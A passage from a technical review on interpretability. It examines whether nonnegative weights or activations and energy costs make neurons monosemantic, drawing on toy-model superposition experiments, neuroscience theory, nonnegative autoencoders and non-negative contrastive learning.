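The counterexample uses the two uniform features and four ReLU neurons. Let u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. The neurons compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), and the readout recovers u as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). Neuroscientists call this an ON-OFF code because one neuron in each pair responds to positive values and the other to negative values. The code needs no bias, and every neuron responds to both features. Its mean squared activity is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same total readout weight.

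An unmixed ON-OFF code, with ReLU(s₁), ReLU(−s₁), ReLU(s₂) and ReLU(−s₂), also has an energy of 2/3, so the saving doesn't come from mixing. Because ReLU(s)² + ReLU(−s)² = s² for any value s, rotating the features leaves the total energy unchanged. When neurons come in such pairs, nonnegativity no longer favours the feature axes, and the features can again be rotated freely, which the constraint was supposed to prevent.

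Whether splitting pays depends on sparsity. *Convex Efficient Coding* solves the problem for a single variable I and any nonlinear nonnegative code with a linear readout and bias. For a variable that is never negative and often zero, one channel is enough if

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

Otherwise the best code has separate ON and OFF neurons. As the variable becomes sparser, the OFF neurons cover a smaller range and finally disappear. The paper uses this to explain why the retina, whose signals are dense, has ON and OFF cells while sparser codes in the cortex do not.

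A toy-model feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active, meets the condition if p is below 4/7. This suggests that the counterexample is mainly a problem for dense features, but the threshold is for one variable, and nobody has proved an equivalent for many. ON-OFF splitting is the reverse of superposition because it uses two neurons for one feature.

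### What trained networks do

Whittington and colleagues trained networks on random mixtures of six independent features. In a linear network with one hidden layer of 188 neurons, the hidden neurons became selective for single features only when the network had all three ingredients: nonnegative activity, a cost on activity and a cost on weights. Removing any one of them brought mixed neurons back. Penalties for dense activity or dense weights did not separate the features either, so the effect isn't a by-product of the many zeros that ReLU produces. (Categories are an exception, and there a sparsity penalty on activity worked as well.)

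Deeper ReLU networks partly followed the same pattern. With five hidden layers and linearly mixed inputs, every layer separated the features. When the experimenters cubed the inputs, only the later layers became selective. The early layers stayed mixed even though the constraints applied to them too. This mixing was not necessarily superposition, since each layer had at least 180 neurons for six features.

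They also tested a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds it. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes with six known features, the constrained version scored as well as or better than many specialised methods while reconstructing the images accurately. On a second dataset, the standard models with the cleanest units reconstructed badly because they left some units unused.

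Dorrell and colleagues tested the range condition more directly. In their "what and where" task, a network receives a 9 × 9 image with one pixel on. The image has nine regions of nine pixels each, and the network outputs which region the pixel is in ("where") and its position within that region ("what"). With ReLU and the energy costs, the 25 neurons in the hidden layer split into two groups, one for each answer. Without these constraints, the networks also solved the task, but their neurons responded to both.

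They then changed which combinations of "what" and "where" appeared in training.

| Change to the training data | Effect on the constrained network |
|---|---|
| One combination removed at a corner | Neurons stay separate |
| More combinations removed around that corner | Neurons mix |
| Combinations removed along the diagonals | Neurons stay separate |
| Combinations on the diagonal repeated | Less mixing than from an equally informative corner cut |

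All four changes make "what" and "where" statistically dependent, but only cutting deep into a corner seriously damages the separation. An autoencoder with three features and six hidden units behaved similarly. This is good evidence that the range condition holds in nonlinear networks as a trend, though not as an exact threshold.

Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step, gave a neater confirmation. They had to produce two cosine waves. When one frequency is twice the other, the waves can never both be −1, because cos 2t equals 1 whenever cos t is −1. Their joint range is therefore missing corners, and the networks mixed the two waves. When the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to every combination of values, and the networks separated them.

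### Grid cells and rewards

The theory also accounts for two experiments on rodents that seemed to conflict. Grid cells, in a brain region called the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice. In 2019 Butler and colleagues reported that rewards rotated the lattice but the cells still responded only to position. In the same year Boccara and colleagues reported that the lattice warped towards rewards, so that cells responded to a mixture of position and reward.

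Dorrell and colleagues attribute the difference to which combinations of reward and position could occur. Butler's animals sometimes foraged for randomly placed rewards, so every combination was possible. Boccara's rewards stayed in fixed places for the day, which ruled some combinations out. Recurrent networks trained on a simulated version kept reward and position in separate neurons as long as some rooms had random rewards, and mixed them when all the rooms had fixed ones. Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether reward and position were independent, but they were independent in neither experiment.

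The theory matches the overall pattern of already known results, and Dorrell and colleagues say that it still needs experimental validation.

In another of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. To an observer who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both known objects. An incomplete list of features can therefore make a monosemantic neuron look polysemantic.

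### More features than neurons

None of the separation theorems covers superposition. Whittington and colleagues assume at least as many neurons as features, Dorrell and colleagues assume more neurons than features, and *Convex Efficient Coding* assumes more neurons than input dimensions and more input dimensions than features. The shared assumption of at least as many neurons as features would be hard to drop, because a linear readout from m neurons can recover at most m independently varying features. With more features than that, no code satisfies the theorems' requirement of exact reconstruction.

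The proof in *Convex Efficient Coding* starts from an even wider layer, with more neurons than data points. The result also holds for narrower layers if the best wide solution uses few enough neurons to fit, but this still requires at least one neuron per feature.

The experiments also used many more neurons than features, with 188 neurons for six features and 25 for two. So the theorems explain how nonnegative activity and an energy cost can align rotated features with the neuron axes, which removes polysemanticity but not superposition. They do not predict whether a layer too narrow to give each feature its own neuron would drop features, overlap them or shift the overlap elsewhere.

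Whittington and Dorrell (2026) are more optimistic in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* They argue that nonnegativity and energy efficiency make artificial networks easier to interpret too, and that the brain may be more interpretable than people often think. They repeat the condition that the features' range must be square enough, but do not discuss having too few neurons.

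Ordinary networks also meet the assumptions only in part. Many use ReLU and a penalty on weights, but a penalty on activity is less common, and the ablations suggest that all three are needed. The theorems describe the code that uses the least energy, which training may not reach if, for example, the random starting weights leave several features on one neuron. A missing activity penalty, an unsuitable range, overlapping input directions or too few neurons could each explain why InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron was polysemantic despite its ReLU. The theorems can't be used to tell which without a list of the network's features.

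## Experiments on small networks with known features

The energy theorems assume at least one neuron per feature. Trained toy models can have fewer neurons than features, and they also show which solutions training reaches. But they give only indirect evidence about the two constraints, because none of the networks below restricts the signs of its weights. Some have nonnegative activations, while others have a penalty on activity, extra neurons or a fixed number of nonzero weights.

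### Antipodal pairs in the unconstrained model

Elhage and colleagues first trained the toy model with a linear hidden layer and weights of either sign. It had 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. When features were dense, the network gave the five most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the other 15, as a linear network would. When features were sparser, it also stored some less important ones in antipodal pairs. At still higher sparsity, even the most important features shared dimensions, and the features formed other geometric arrangements besides pairs. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

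With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, training arranged the features in antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity levels. It also produced triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. A nonnegative W rules out all of these shapes, because each contains directions more than 90 degrees apart and nonnegative vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart.

The pentagon also contains positive overlaps, the only kind that a nonnegative W allows. It appeared when the network had to represent five features, each active 5 percent of the time, in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is about 0.31 of the signal. The trained network removed this interference with a slightly negative bias and lengthened the feature directions to make up for the lost signal. Training can therefore find a bias that filters out interference, as a nonnegative code needs, at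 least when the overlaps are mild.

### Nonnegative activations do not keep neurons clean

In the next version, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This makes the activations nonnegative but leaves the signs of W free. The network had ten features and five neurons, and each feature was 25 percent less important than the one before. Such small networks are hard to train, so for each result they showed, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

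In this narrow layer, the ReLU kept activations nonnegative, which aligned features with individual neurons but did not stop features from sharing a neuron. With dense features, many neurons each represented a single feature. As features became sparser, neurons came to represent two features and then more, and some networks contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. These networks were the best of 1,000 runs, so the sharing was probably not due to bad luck in training.

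Two features cannot share one neuron as an antipodal pair, because if h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), feature 2 alone leaves the neuron at zero and its value is lost. Elhage and colleagues found that the networks typically represented features with sets of neurons instead, as in the pair code described earlier.

Negative weights are still useful in such codes. Suppose each of six features has a weight of 1/√2 on a different pair of the four neurons, and −1/√2 on the other two. A lone feature activates only its pair, because ReLU removes the negative inputs to the other neurons. The readout works like the earlier one with negative outgoing weights, and recovers a lone feature at any strength without a bias.

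Even the limited effect of the hidden ReLU disappeared when the network had hidden biases, which training made positive, as mentioned earlier. One neuron can then hold an antipodal pair after all:

h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1)

x′₁ = ReLU(h − 1), x′₂ = ReLU(1 − h)

Both features lie between 0 and 1, so the hidden ReLU never receives a negative input, and the outputs are the same as in the linear model. The positive bias makes the neuron more active, so an energy penalty like the one in the theorems would discourage that bias.

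Elhage and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of the model. Its task is to copy the input, and the hidden ReLU only makes that harder.

### Computing absolute values

They therefore designed a task that needs the hidden ReLU. The inputs now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each one. It has separate incoming and outgoing weights, W₁ and W₂, and both can have either sign:

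h = ReLU(W₁x)

y = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron responded to one feature when features were dense, but neurons became polysemantic when features were sparse. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons remained monosemantic while a few became highly polysemantic. The neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic.

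One of the trained networks contained the inhibition circuit mentioned earlier, which Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition with inhibition. Its main neuron has incoming weights of 2 from feature a and −½ from feature b, and outgoing weights of ½ to the output for a and 2 to the output for b.

| Input | Neuron's activation | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
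| b = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

If all four weights had a size of 1, each feature would cause a false signal of 1 in the other's output. The unequal weights reduce one false signal to ¼ and raise the other to 4. A second neuron, which fires when a is positive, cancels the larger signal through a strong negative weight to the output for b. If its activation is 1 and that weight is −4 or lower, the false signal falls to zero or below, and the output ReLU sets any negative value to zero. The squared error from the two false signals is then 1/16 instead of 2.

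Requiring nonnegative incoming weights would forbid the −½, along with every neuron that computes ReLU(−x). It would not forbid the inhibition, which uses an outgoing weight. The circuit could still serve the positive values of both features, with incoming weights of 2 and ½. If the neurons also had biases, the network could even compute absolute values exactly:

|x| = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

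for x between −1 and 1. Both incoming weights are positive, and the subtraction has moved to an outgoing weight.

Requiring nonnegative outgoing weights would instead forbid the inhibition. A bias of −4 on the output for b would remove the false signal, but it would also erase the correct signal of 1. Requiring both sets of weights to be nonnegative would prevent this circuit only by making the task impossible. No output could fall when an input rises, whatever the network's width or biases, but the absolute value falls as x rises from −1 to 0.

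### Penalties, starting biases and extra neurons

Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition in the copying models by adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations to the loss, but this increased the reconstruction error. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance, especially those not aligned with a neuron. This report calls such features dropped. Adversarial training, which exposes the network to inputs altered to cause errors, also reduced superposition, but eliminating it required alterations 80 percent as large as the input itself.

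Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, made neurons respond more selectively to single features without increasing the loss. A fixed random projection compressed 512 features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers. The network then had to recover all 512 features from these numbers. Its weights could take either sign, and the largest versions had at least 1,024 ReLU neurons. To score a neuron, they switched on each feature by itself and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this score was above 0.999.

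Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Higher rates produced more monosemantic neurons. In the network trained at the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had nearly monosemantic neurons. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases.

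Jermyn and colleagues then started training with biases of about −1. At first no neuron fired, so the loss could not train them. A small weight decay gradually pulled the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, and they switched it off for the second half of training. Networks at every learning rate now became highly monosemantic, with a slightly lower loss than before. The method was less reliable when the task was to compute absolute values, where it also needed a high learning rate or a weaker decay.

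Even the cleanest networks kept about 64 neurons that responded to most features. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute an approximately linear correction to the network's confidence in its output. Because the group is small, a count of clean neurons would show near-complete success without revealing that the remaining neurons do a different job.

The monosemantic networks had more neurons than features, so these results do not show that a narrow layer can become monosemantic without a tradeoff. Simple attempts to reduce computation by making the weights sparse raised the loss substantially. The 64 input numbers still held 512 features in superposition, regardless of what happened in the hidden layer.

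A sign constraint could also interfere with this solution. To pick one feature out of a random projection, a neuron has to match that feature's direction, which normally has both positive and negative entries. Nonnegative incoming weights would prevent that match, even though the layer has plenty of neurons.

### Sharing by chance

Random starting weights can leave several features on one neuron even when there are neurons to spare. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect. A longer report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a toy model with the same weights for compression and readout, no biases and an L1 penalty on hidden activations. Each training example contains one active feature.

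The penalty takes the same amount off every weight, while the benefit of representing a feature strengthens its weights in proportion to their size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one where its starting weight was largest. With n features and m neurons, the probability that two given features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron is 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of these collisions is about n²/(2m).

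When two features share a neuron and their weights on it have opposite signs, each causes negative interference in the other's output. ReLU removes this interference, so both features stay on the neuron. If the signs are the same, the interference is positive and shrinks both weights until the neuron stops representing at least one of the features. About half of these collisions last, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is between two and three. The experiments matched the predicted trend.

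Of all the toy-model results, this one gives the best reason to expect a sign constraint to help. With nonnegative weights, every collision would be unstable. But a feature that loses its neuron needs another one to move to. If the penalty has already reduced its other weights to zero, the constraint could cause the network to drop the feature. A negative output bias might also let two features of the same sign keep sharing a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues tested neither nonnegative weights nor a negative output bias.

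The result also depends on features never occurring together. In a comment on the report, one reader predicted that chance sharing would become much rarer, perhaps disappearing, if features often occurred together. The authors considered this plausible but replied that unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. They also suggested separating shared features by duplicating a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes one feature.

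### Splitting neurons without adding weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a logical task. The input is a list of 32 true-or-false statements in eight groups of four, and the answer is "yes" if every statement in at least one group is true. Each group counts as a feature. They split each neuron into two, gave each new neuron half of the original's incoming weights, and removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same. They did not restrict the signs of the weights.

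A network with eight neurons reached 78.7 percent accuracy. Splitting its neurons at random raised accuracy to 88.7 percent. Splitting them to keep the statements in each group together raised it to 99.4 percent, but this method requires knowing the features in advance.

Kong and colleagues attribute the first network's errors to features sharing neurons. The network had enough neurons to avoid this sharing, but training did not produce that solution. Eight neurons are enough for eight groups if each neuron has a weight of 1 on the four statements in its group and a bias of −3, so that it fires only if all four are true. Adding up the neurons' outputs and applying a threshold then gives the right answer every time. Every weight in this solution is nonnegative, and the clean neurons that Kong and colleagues observed had the same form, with four positive weights, a negative bias and a positive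 outgoing weight.

When there are more groups than neurons, there are too few neurons for each group to have its own. In networks with eight neurons, the relative gain from splitting grew until there were about 16 groups and then levelled off. Part of the gain comes from having fewer collisions. Two groups of four statements can collide only in a neuron that receives all eight statements. If each new neuron keeps a random half of the inputs, the probability that it keeps all eight is about 1/2⁸. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was.

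Random splitting can also separate statements that belong together. In the eight-neuron network, it leaves roughly 40 percent of the groups without a neuron that receives all four statements. This may be one reason random splitting helped less.

### Features that occur together

Interference, treated so far as an error to remove, can help when features are correlated. If "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, a readout for "Christmas" that also responds a little to "December" will often be more accurate.

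Elhage and colleagues trained networks on correlated features and found that how a network represented them consistently depended on how much room it had. With enough room, the network made the features' directions orthogonal. With less, it placed the directions close together, so that their interference was positive. With still less, it merged the features and represented only their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions.

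A nonnegative W allows all three arrangements for correlated features. Suppose two features share one dimension. They are always active together, with probability p, but their values are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Merging them with weights of 1/√2 gives an expected squared error of p/12. The antipodal code gives p/3, and dropping one feature gives almost as much error when p is small. For independent sparse features, the antipodal code was far better than merging. The sign constraint should therefore increase error only slightly for features that usually occur together, and much more for those that rarely do.

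Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied more realistic correlations. They trained the standard toy model, with weights of either sign, to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Each word was a feature, so the true feature values were known, but the correlations between features came from real text.

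With 200 hidden dimensions, the learned directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalizes large weights. They attribute the return to the smaller weights needed by a solution that relies on correlations. The standard solution, in which ReLU filters out interference, needs a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so its squared weights sum to roughly the number of features. The correlation-based solution can project the data onto its main directions of variation, and its squared weights then sum to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the first sum is about ten times the second.

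In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues varied the width of a network with 12 features whose correlations followed a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features to match those correlations. With six to ten, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. With 12, it gave each feature its own orthogonal direction.

A nonnegative W would permit the clusters but not the antipodal pairs, so it might push a network of intermediate width back towards grouping correlated features. The network's neurons could then look monosemantic to an observer who saw "Christmas" and "December" as parts of one topic, even if the network could no longer distinguish them. An experiment has to test inputs in which one feature appears without the other to detect this.

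### The missing test

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the toy model with a nonnegative or simplex-constrained W and then counts the features. This would be the most direct test of the question, and it would be cheap to run. A suitable design would use 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions, as in one of Elhage and colleagues' networks, and vary only the constraints and feature sparsity. The earlier calculations suggest what to expect:

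| Incoming weights | Output bias | Readout weights | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign | Free | Same as incoming | Antipodal pairs and similar shapes |
| Nonnegative | Free | Same as incoming | Dropping at moderate sparsity, sharing at high sparsity |
| Nonnegative | Nonnegative | Same as incoming | No gain from sharing |
| Nonnegative | Free | Separate, either sign | Nearly as many features as without the constraint, on shared neurons |
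| Columns sum to one | Free | Same as incoming | Forced sharing, because no column can be zero |
| Columns sum to one | Free | Separate, either sign | Same as for nonnegative weights |

The last row follows from the earlier construction that makes any signed code nonnegative with one extra neuron. All the columns it produces have the same sum, so a single rescaling makes each column sum to one, and the readout can undo it.

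Comparing shared and separate readout weights matters more with a sign constraint than without one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* analyzes large toy models with separate, unconstrained input and readout weights. Multiplying the two weight matrices gives the effect of each feature on each output, and the unwanted effects are small and average zero. If both matrices are nonnegative, the unwanted effects can average zero only if all of them are zero. A separate readout with negative weights can let positive and negative effects cancel on average again.

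The counts also need an unconstrained baseline, because a missing feature is not necessarily an effect of the constraint. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that the unconstrained model can also leave out some features, even when all are equally important. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay changes the degree of superposition, so every version should use the same weight decay. Squared error also allows large errors on a few features, and repeating the runs with a loss that punishes large errors more heavily would show how much the dropping of features depends on the loss.

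The networks in these experiments should have no path around the constrained layer. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examined a toy model that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. The model's advantage came from unintended mixing of its inputs through a path that bypassed its neurons, and it disappeared when the experimenters removed the mixing.

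Each version would need many random starts. Shi and colleagues point out that the published maps of when features share dimensions describe the solutions training reached, which may not be the best ones. Reporting both the lowest-loss run and the typical run would separate what the constraint permits from what training finds. A second set of runs, with 160 neurons for the same 80 features, would test whether nonnegative weights stop features from sharing neurons by chance. If they did so without losing features, the constraint would have removed accidental polysemanticity, but only the runs with 20 dimensions could show its effect on superposition.

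## Image models trained with nonnegative weights or features

Several researchers trained networks with nonnegative weights on images years before Elhage and colleagues built the toy model. They wanted hidden neurons that people could understand, and they judged success mainly by looking at the learned weights. A newer method, non-negative contrastive learning, requires the last layer's activations, rather than the weights, to be nonnegative. Most of these experiments use data whose true features are unknown, so they provide better evidence about whether neurons look interpretable than about superposition.

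### A classifier with nonnegative weights

Zurada (2014), in *Towards Better Understanding of Data*, argued that neural networks are hard to understand partly because terms inside them cancel each other. Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, constrained the neurons' weights to be nonnegative to prevent this cancellation. They trained classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Reuters news stories, and compared the learned patterns with those from principal component analysis and NMF.

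In *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders with Nonnegativity Constraints* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2015), the hidden neurons picked out characteristic parts of digits and groups of related words, and accuracy fell slightly. The neurons were therefore "understandable" in the sense that a person could recognise their patterns of weights. For images, the weights from the pixels into a neuron form a picture, called its receptive field, which shows what activates the neuron most but not how many features the neuron helps represent.

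A network with only nonnegative weights can still use evidence against a class, although none of its scores can fall when an input rises. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, state, citing the 2015 work, that such a network can separate any set of points in any way if its biases are suitably negative. This is possible because the classifier's last step is a softmax over one score per class, and its probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. For example, suppose the score for "blank" is always 0.5 and the score for "ink" equals a pixel's brightness. Neither score uses a negative weight, but the probability of "blank" falls as the pixel gets brighter.

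Requiring nonnegative weights only in the softmax layer does not limit what the network can compute. Adding the same constant to a hidden neuron's weights into every class shifts all the class scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so any softmax layer has an equivalent with nonnegative weights. The constraint limits the network only when it applies to earlier layers, and some of the subtraction it prevents there can happen instead when the softmax compares class scores.

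### Autoencoders with a penalty on negative weights

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict rule. Their network is an autoencoder, which rebuilds its input from a layer of hidden neurons. Training adds this term to the reconstruction error:

(α/2) Σ w², summed over the negative weights only

The penalty applies to the encoder and decoder, which have separate weights, but not to the biases. A second penalty keeps each hidden neuron's average activity near 0.05. The unconstrained baseline uses the same activity penalty, but its weight penalty is an ordinary one that applies to both positive and negative weights.

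They also tested NMF and an earlier autoencoder by Lemme and colleagues. That autoencoder strictly enforces nonnegative weights and, like the toy model, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. The table gives the reconstruction errors on new images, with 196 hidden neurons or factors for the digits and 300 for the ORL faces.

| Method | What is nonnegative | Error, digits | Error, faces |
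|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Activations | 7.50 | 8.64 |
| Autoencoder with sign penalty | Activations, most weights | 1.88 | 5.49 |
| Lemme and colleagues' autoencoder | Weights | 4.38 | 15.74 |
| NMF | Both factors | 2.81 | 7.57 |

The "constrained" autoencoder's reconstruction may be four times better because it was freer to use large positive weights. It would be surprising if a restriction alone caused such an improvement. Both autoencoders had a weight penalty with a coefficient of 0.003, but it applied to all weights in the ordinary autoencoder and only to negative weights in the "constrained" one. For any given set of weights, the "constrained" network's penalty was therefore the same or smaller.

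In *Learning a Deep Part-based Representation by Preserving Data Distribution*, Qin, Shang and colleagues (2020) compared the two autoencoders on digits, using 500 hidden neurons, and also found a much smaller gap. The sign penalty reduced the error by 14 percent, from 3.53 to 3.05, compared with a 75 percent reduction in the original experiment.

The strict autoencoder did worse than the penalised one on both datasets, and worse than the unconstrained one on faces. This may be because an encoder has to infer parts from pixels, which Lee and Seung said requires inhibitory connections. A penalty allows some of these. The strict and penalised autoencoders also differ in their output functions and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of strictness.

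The faces provide better evidence that the penalty affects what neurons respond to. Plain NMF had represented these ORL photographs with whole faces. With the penalty, most neurons responded to several parts of a face together, such as an eye, a nose and a mouth. Raising α from 0.003 to 0.3 produced smaller parts. Since only α changed, the penalty must have made the receptive fields more local.

### Negative weights that survive the penalty

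A squared penalty pushes large negative weights strongly toward zero but hardly moves small ones. Ayinde and Zurada found that many weights in the earlier autoencoder were still negative, so they added an L1 term, which normally pushes equally hard on weights of any size. To keep training stable, they smoothed this term near zero, which makes it another squared penalty for negative weights smaller than 0.1 in size. With the settings they report, adding this term exactly doubles the original penalty's push on those small weights.

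Most of the weights became nonnegative, but small negative weights can still add up in a layer with 784 inputs. A hundred bright pixels with weights of −0.02 together subtract 2 from a neuron's input, and this inhibition would be almost invisible in a picture of the receptive field.

To build classifiers, both groups stacked two autoencoders (Hosseini-Asl and colleagues used only one for Reuters), added a softmax layer and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled data. During fine-tuning, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues penalised negative weights only in the softmax layer, where a sign constraint does not limit what the network can compute. In the digit network, 5.76 percent of the first-layer weights became negative. The final accuracies therefore come from networks that started with mostly nonnegative weights but were not required to keep them.

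| Experiment | Data | Ordinary sparse autoencoder | Squared penalty | With L1 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | MNIST digits | 97.29% | 97.91% | Not tested |
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | NORB toys | 87.26% | 87.76% | Not tested |
| Hosseini-Asl and colleagues | Reuters topics | 78.60% | 81.15% | Not tested |
| Ayinde and Zurada | MNIST digits | 97.7% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
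| Ayinde and Zurada | NORB toys | 81.4% | 81.7% | 81.2% |

The first three rows suggest a small gain in accuracy, but the last two show no consistent difference. The gaps were larger before fine-tuning, when only the softmax layer had been trained on labels. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, the penalised network scored 75.5 percent and the ordinary one 20.0 percent. Guessing would also score 20 percent, so the gap mostly reflects the ordinary network's failure. On Reuters, four different unconstrained autoencoders all scored exactly 39.00 percent, which suggests that their classifiers gave every story the same label.

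Keeping the weights nonnegative throughout training can have a clearer drawback. In *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits* (2025), some input and hidden neurons became permanently inactive during training in a classifier with nonnegative weights between its layers. The same network without the constraint learned slightly faster and was slightly more accurate, at 99.64 percent on new data. A layer with fewer active neurons can give fewer features their own neurons, but the experiment did not track features.

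### How many features did a neuron serve?

Neither autoencoder paper counts the features that each neuron helps represent. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues showed pictures of receptive fields and measured the sparsity of the weights with Hoyer's formula. For the Reuters data, they listed the 20 words with the largest weights into each of seven hidden neurons, chosen from 15 because each matched a recognisable topic.

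Even these lists mix topics. The neuron for company acquisitions has strong weights from "merger", "asset" and "bank", but also from "barrel" and "barley". The list for foreign exchange includes "dollar" and "monetary" along with "rice" and "agriculture". The lists don't show whether these extra words reflect real links between news topics or one neuron serving several features.

A small Reuters network that Ayinde and Zurada built to be easy to interpret comes closest to providing a count of shared neurons. It has ten neurons in its first hidden layer, five in its second and one output for each of ten topics. The output for company earnings depends mostly on neuron 5 of the second layer, then on neuron 3 and to some extent on neuron 4. The output for acquisitions depends on neurons 5 and 3, and to some extent on neuron 2. The two topics therefore share their two main neurons, and each has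 a different, weaker third neuron that helps tell them apart.

If we treat each topic as a feature, this layer has fewer neurons than features, and the features share neurons even though most of the weights are nonnegative. This resembles the earlier codes in which each feature uses its own combination of neurons. The sharing is weak evidence of superposition, because earnings and acquisitions are related and neuron 5 could represent business news in general.

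Ayinde and Zurada also trained a network with ten and then five hidden neurons on three categories of NORB toys. It mistook two of five sample animals for airplanes, which they attributed partly to a lack of hidden neurons that captured the animals' features. The network may have dropped those features, but they did not compare it with an unconstrained network of the same size.

### Contrastive learning as matrix factorization

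Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The network learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, such as cropped or recoloured versions, and dissimilar outputs for different images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, added a ReLU to the network's final output. This makes the output activations nonnegative, but the weights can still have either sign.

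One version of the training loss is

L = −2⟨f(x)·f(x⁺)⟩ + ⟨(f(x)·f(x⁻))²⟩

where f(x) is the list of output activations for a copy x, x⁺ is another copy of the same image and x⁻ is a copy of an image drawn independently. The angle brackets denote averages.

To see the connection with NMF, imagine a table with a row and a column for every possible copy. The entry for x and y is P(x, y)/√(P(x)P(y)), where P(x, y) is the probability of drawing the two as a matching pair. Suppose we approximate this table by FFᵀ, where row x of F is √P(x) f(x). The squared error is

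Σ [P(x, y)/√(P(x)P(y)) − √(P(x)P(y)) f(x)·f(y)]²

Multiplying out the square gives three sums. The first does not depend on the network, and the other two make up L. Minimising L therefore factorises the table, and if f cannot be negative, the result is an NMF whose two factors are the same matrix. The table describes which copies belong together, not pixel values. It is too large to write down, so a network computes the rows of F when needed.

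This equivalence is exact only for the loss above. Most of the experiments used another contrastive loss, InfoNCE, but a test with the loss above gave similar results.

### Why the output axes stop being arbitrary

The loss depends only on dot products between outputs, so without the ReLU, rotating the outputs doesn't change the loss, just as rotating the toy model's hidden layer doesn't.

The ReLU can remove this freedom. Suppose that for each dimension, some image activates only that dimension. A rotation turns that image's output into a positive multiple of one row of the rotation matrix. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so every row must be nonnegative. The rows are also orthogonal, so no two can have nonzero entries in the same column, and the rotation can only reorder the dimensions.

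Wang and colleagues use this argument to prove a uniqueness theorem. They assume that the images belong to m latent classes, which are groups that need not match any label, such as particular breeds of dog. They also assume that the two copies in a matching pair are drawn independently from the same class, that each class has an image belonging to it alone and that the network has exactly m output dimensions. The only best solution, up to order, then has one dimension for each class c:

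f_c(x) = P(c | x)/√P(c)

An image that certainly belongs to one class activates one dimension. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, every image activated at least two dimensions, but about 70 percent activated fewer than 20. Wang and colleagues consider the assumption approximately true.

The theorem does not cover superposition, because it requires as many dimensions as classes. Wang and colleagues say that the number of dimensions can always be increased if there are too few. If k dimensions must represent m > k classes that do not overlap, the smallest possible factorization error is m − k. Dropping m − k classes achieves this error, and so does merging classes until k groups remain. As in the linear networks described earlier, superposition does not lower the error further, and the sign constraint does not determine whether classes are dropped or merged.

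InfoNCE compares outputs by the angle between them and ignores their length, so the network cannot drop a class by shrinking its outputs towards zero. When there are more than k classes, their nonnegative outputs cannot all be orthogonal in k dimensions, so some classes must overlap.
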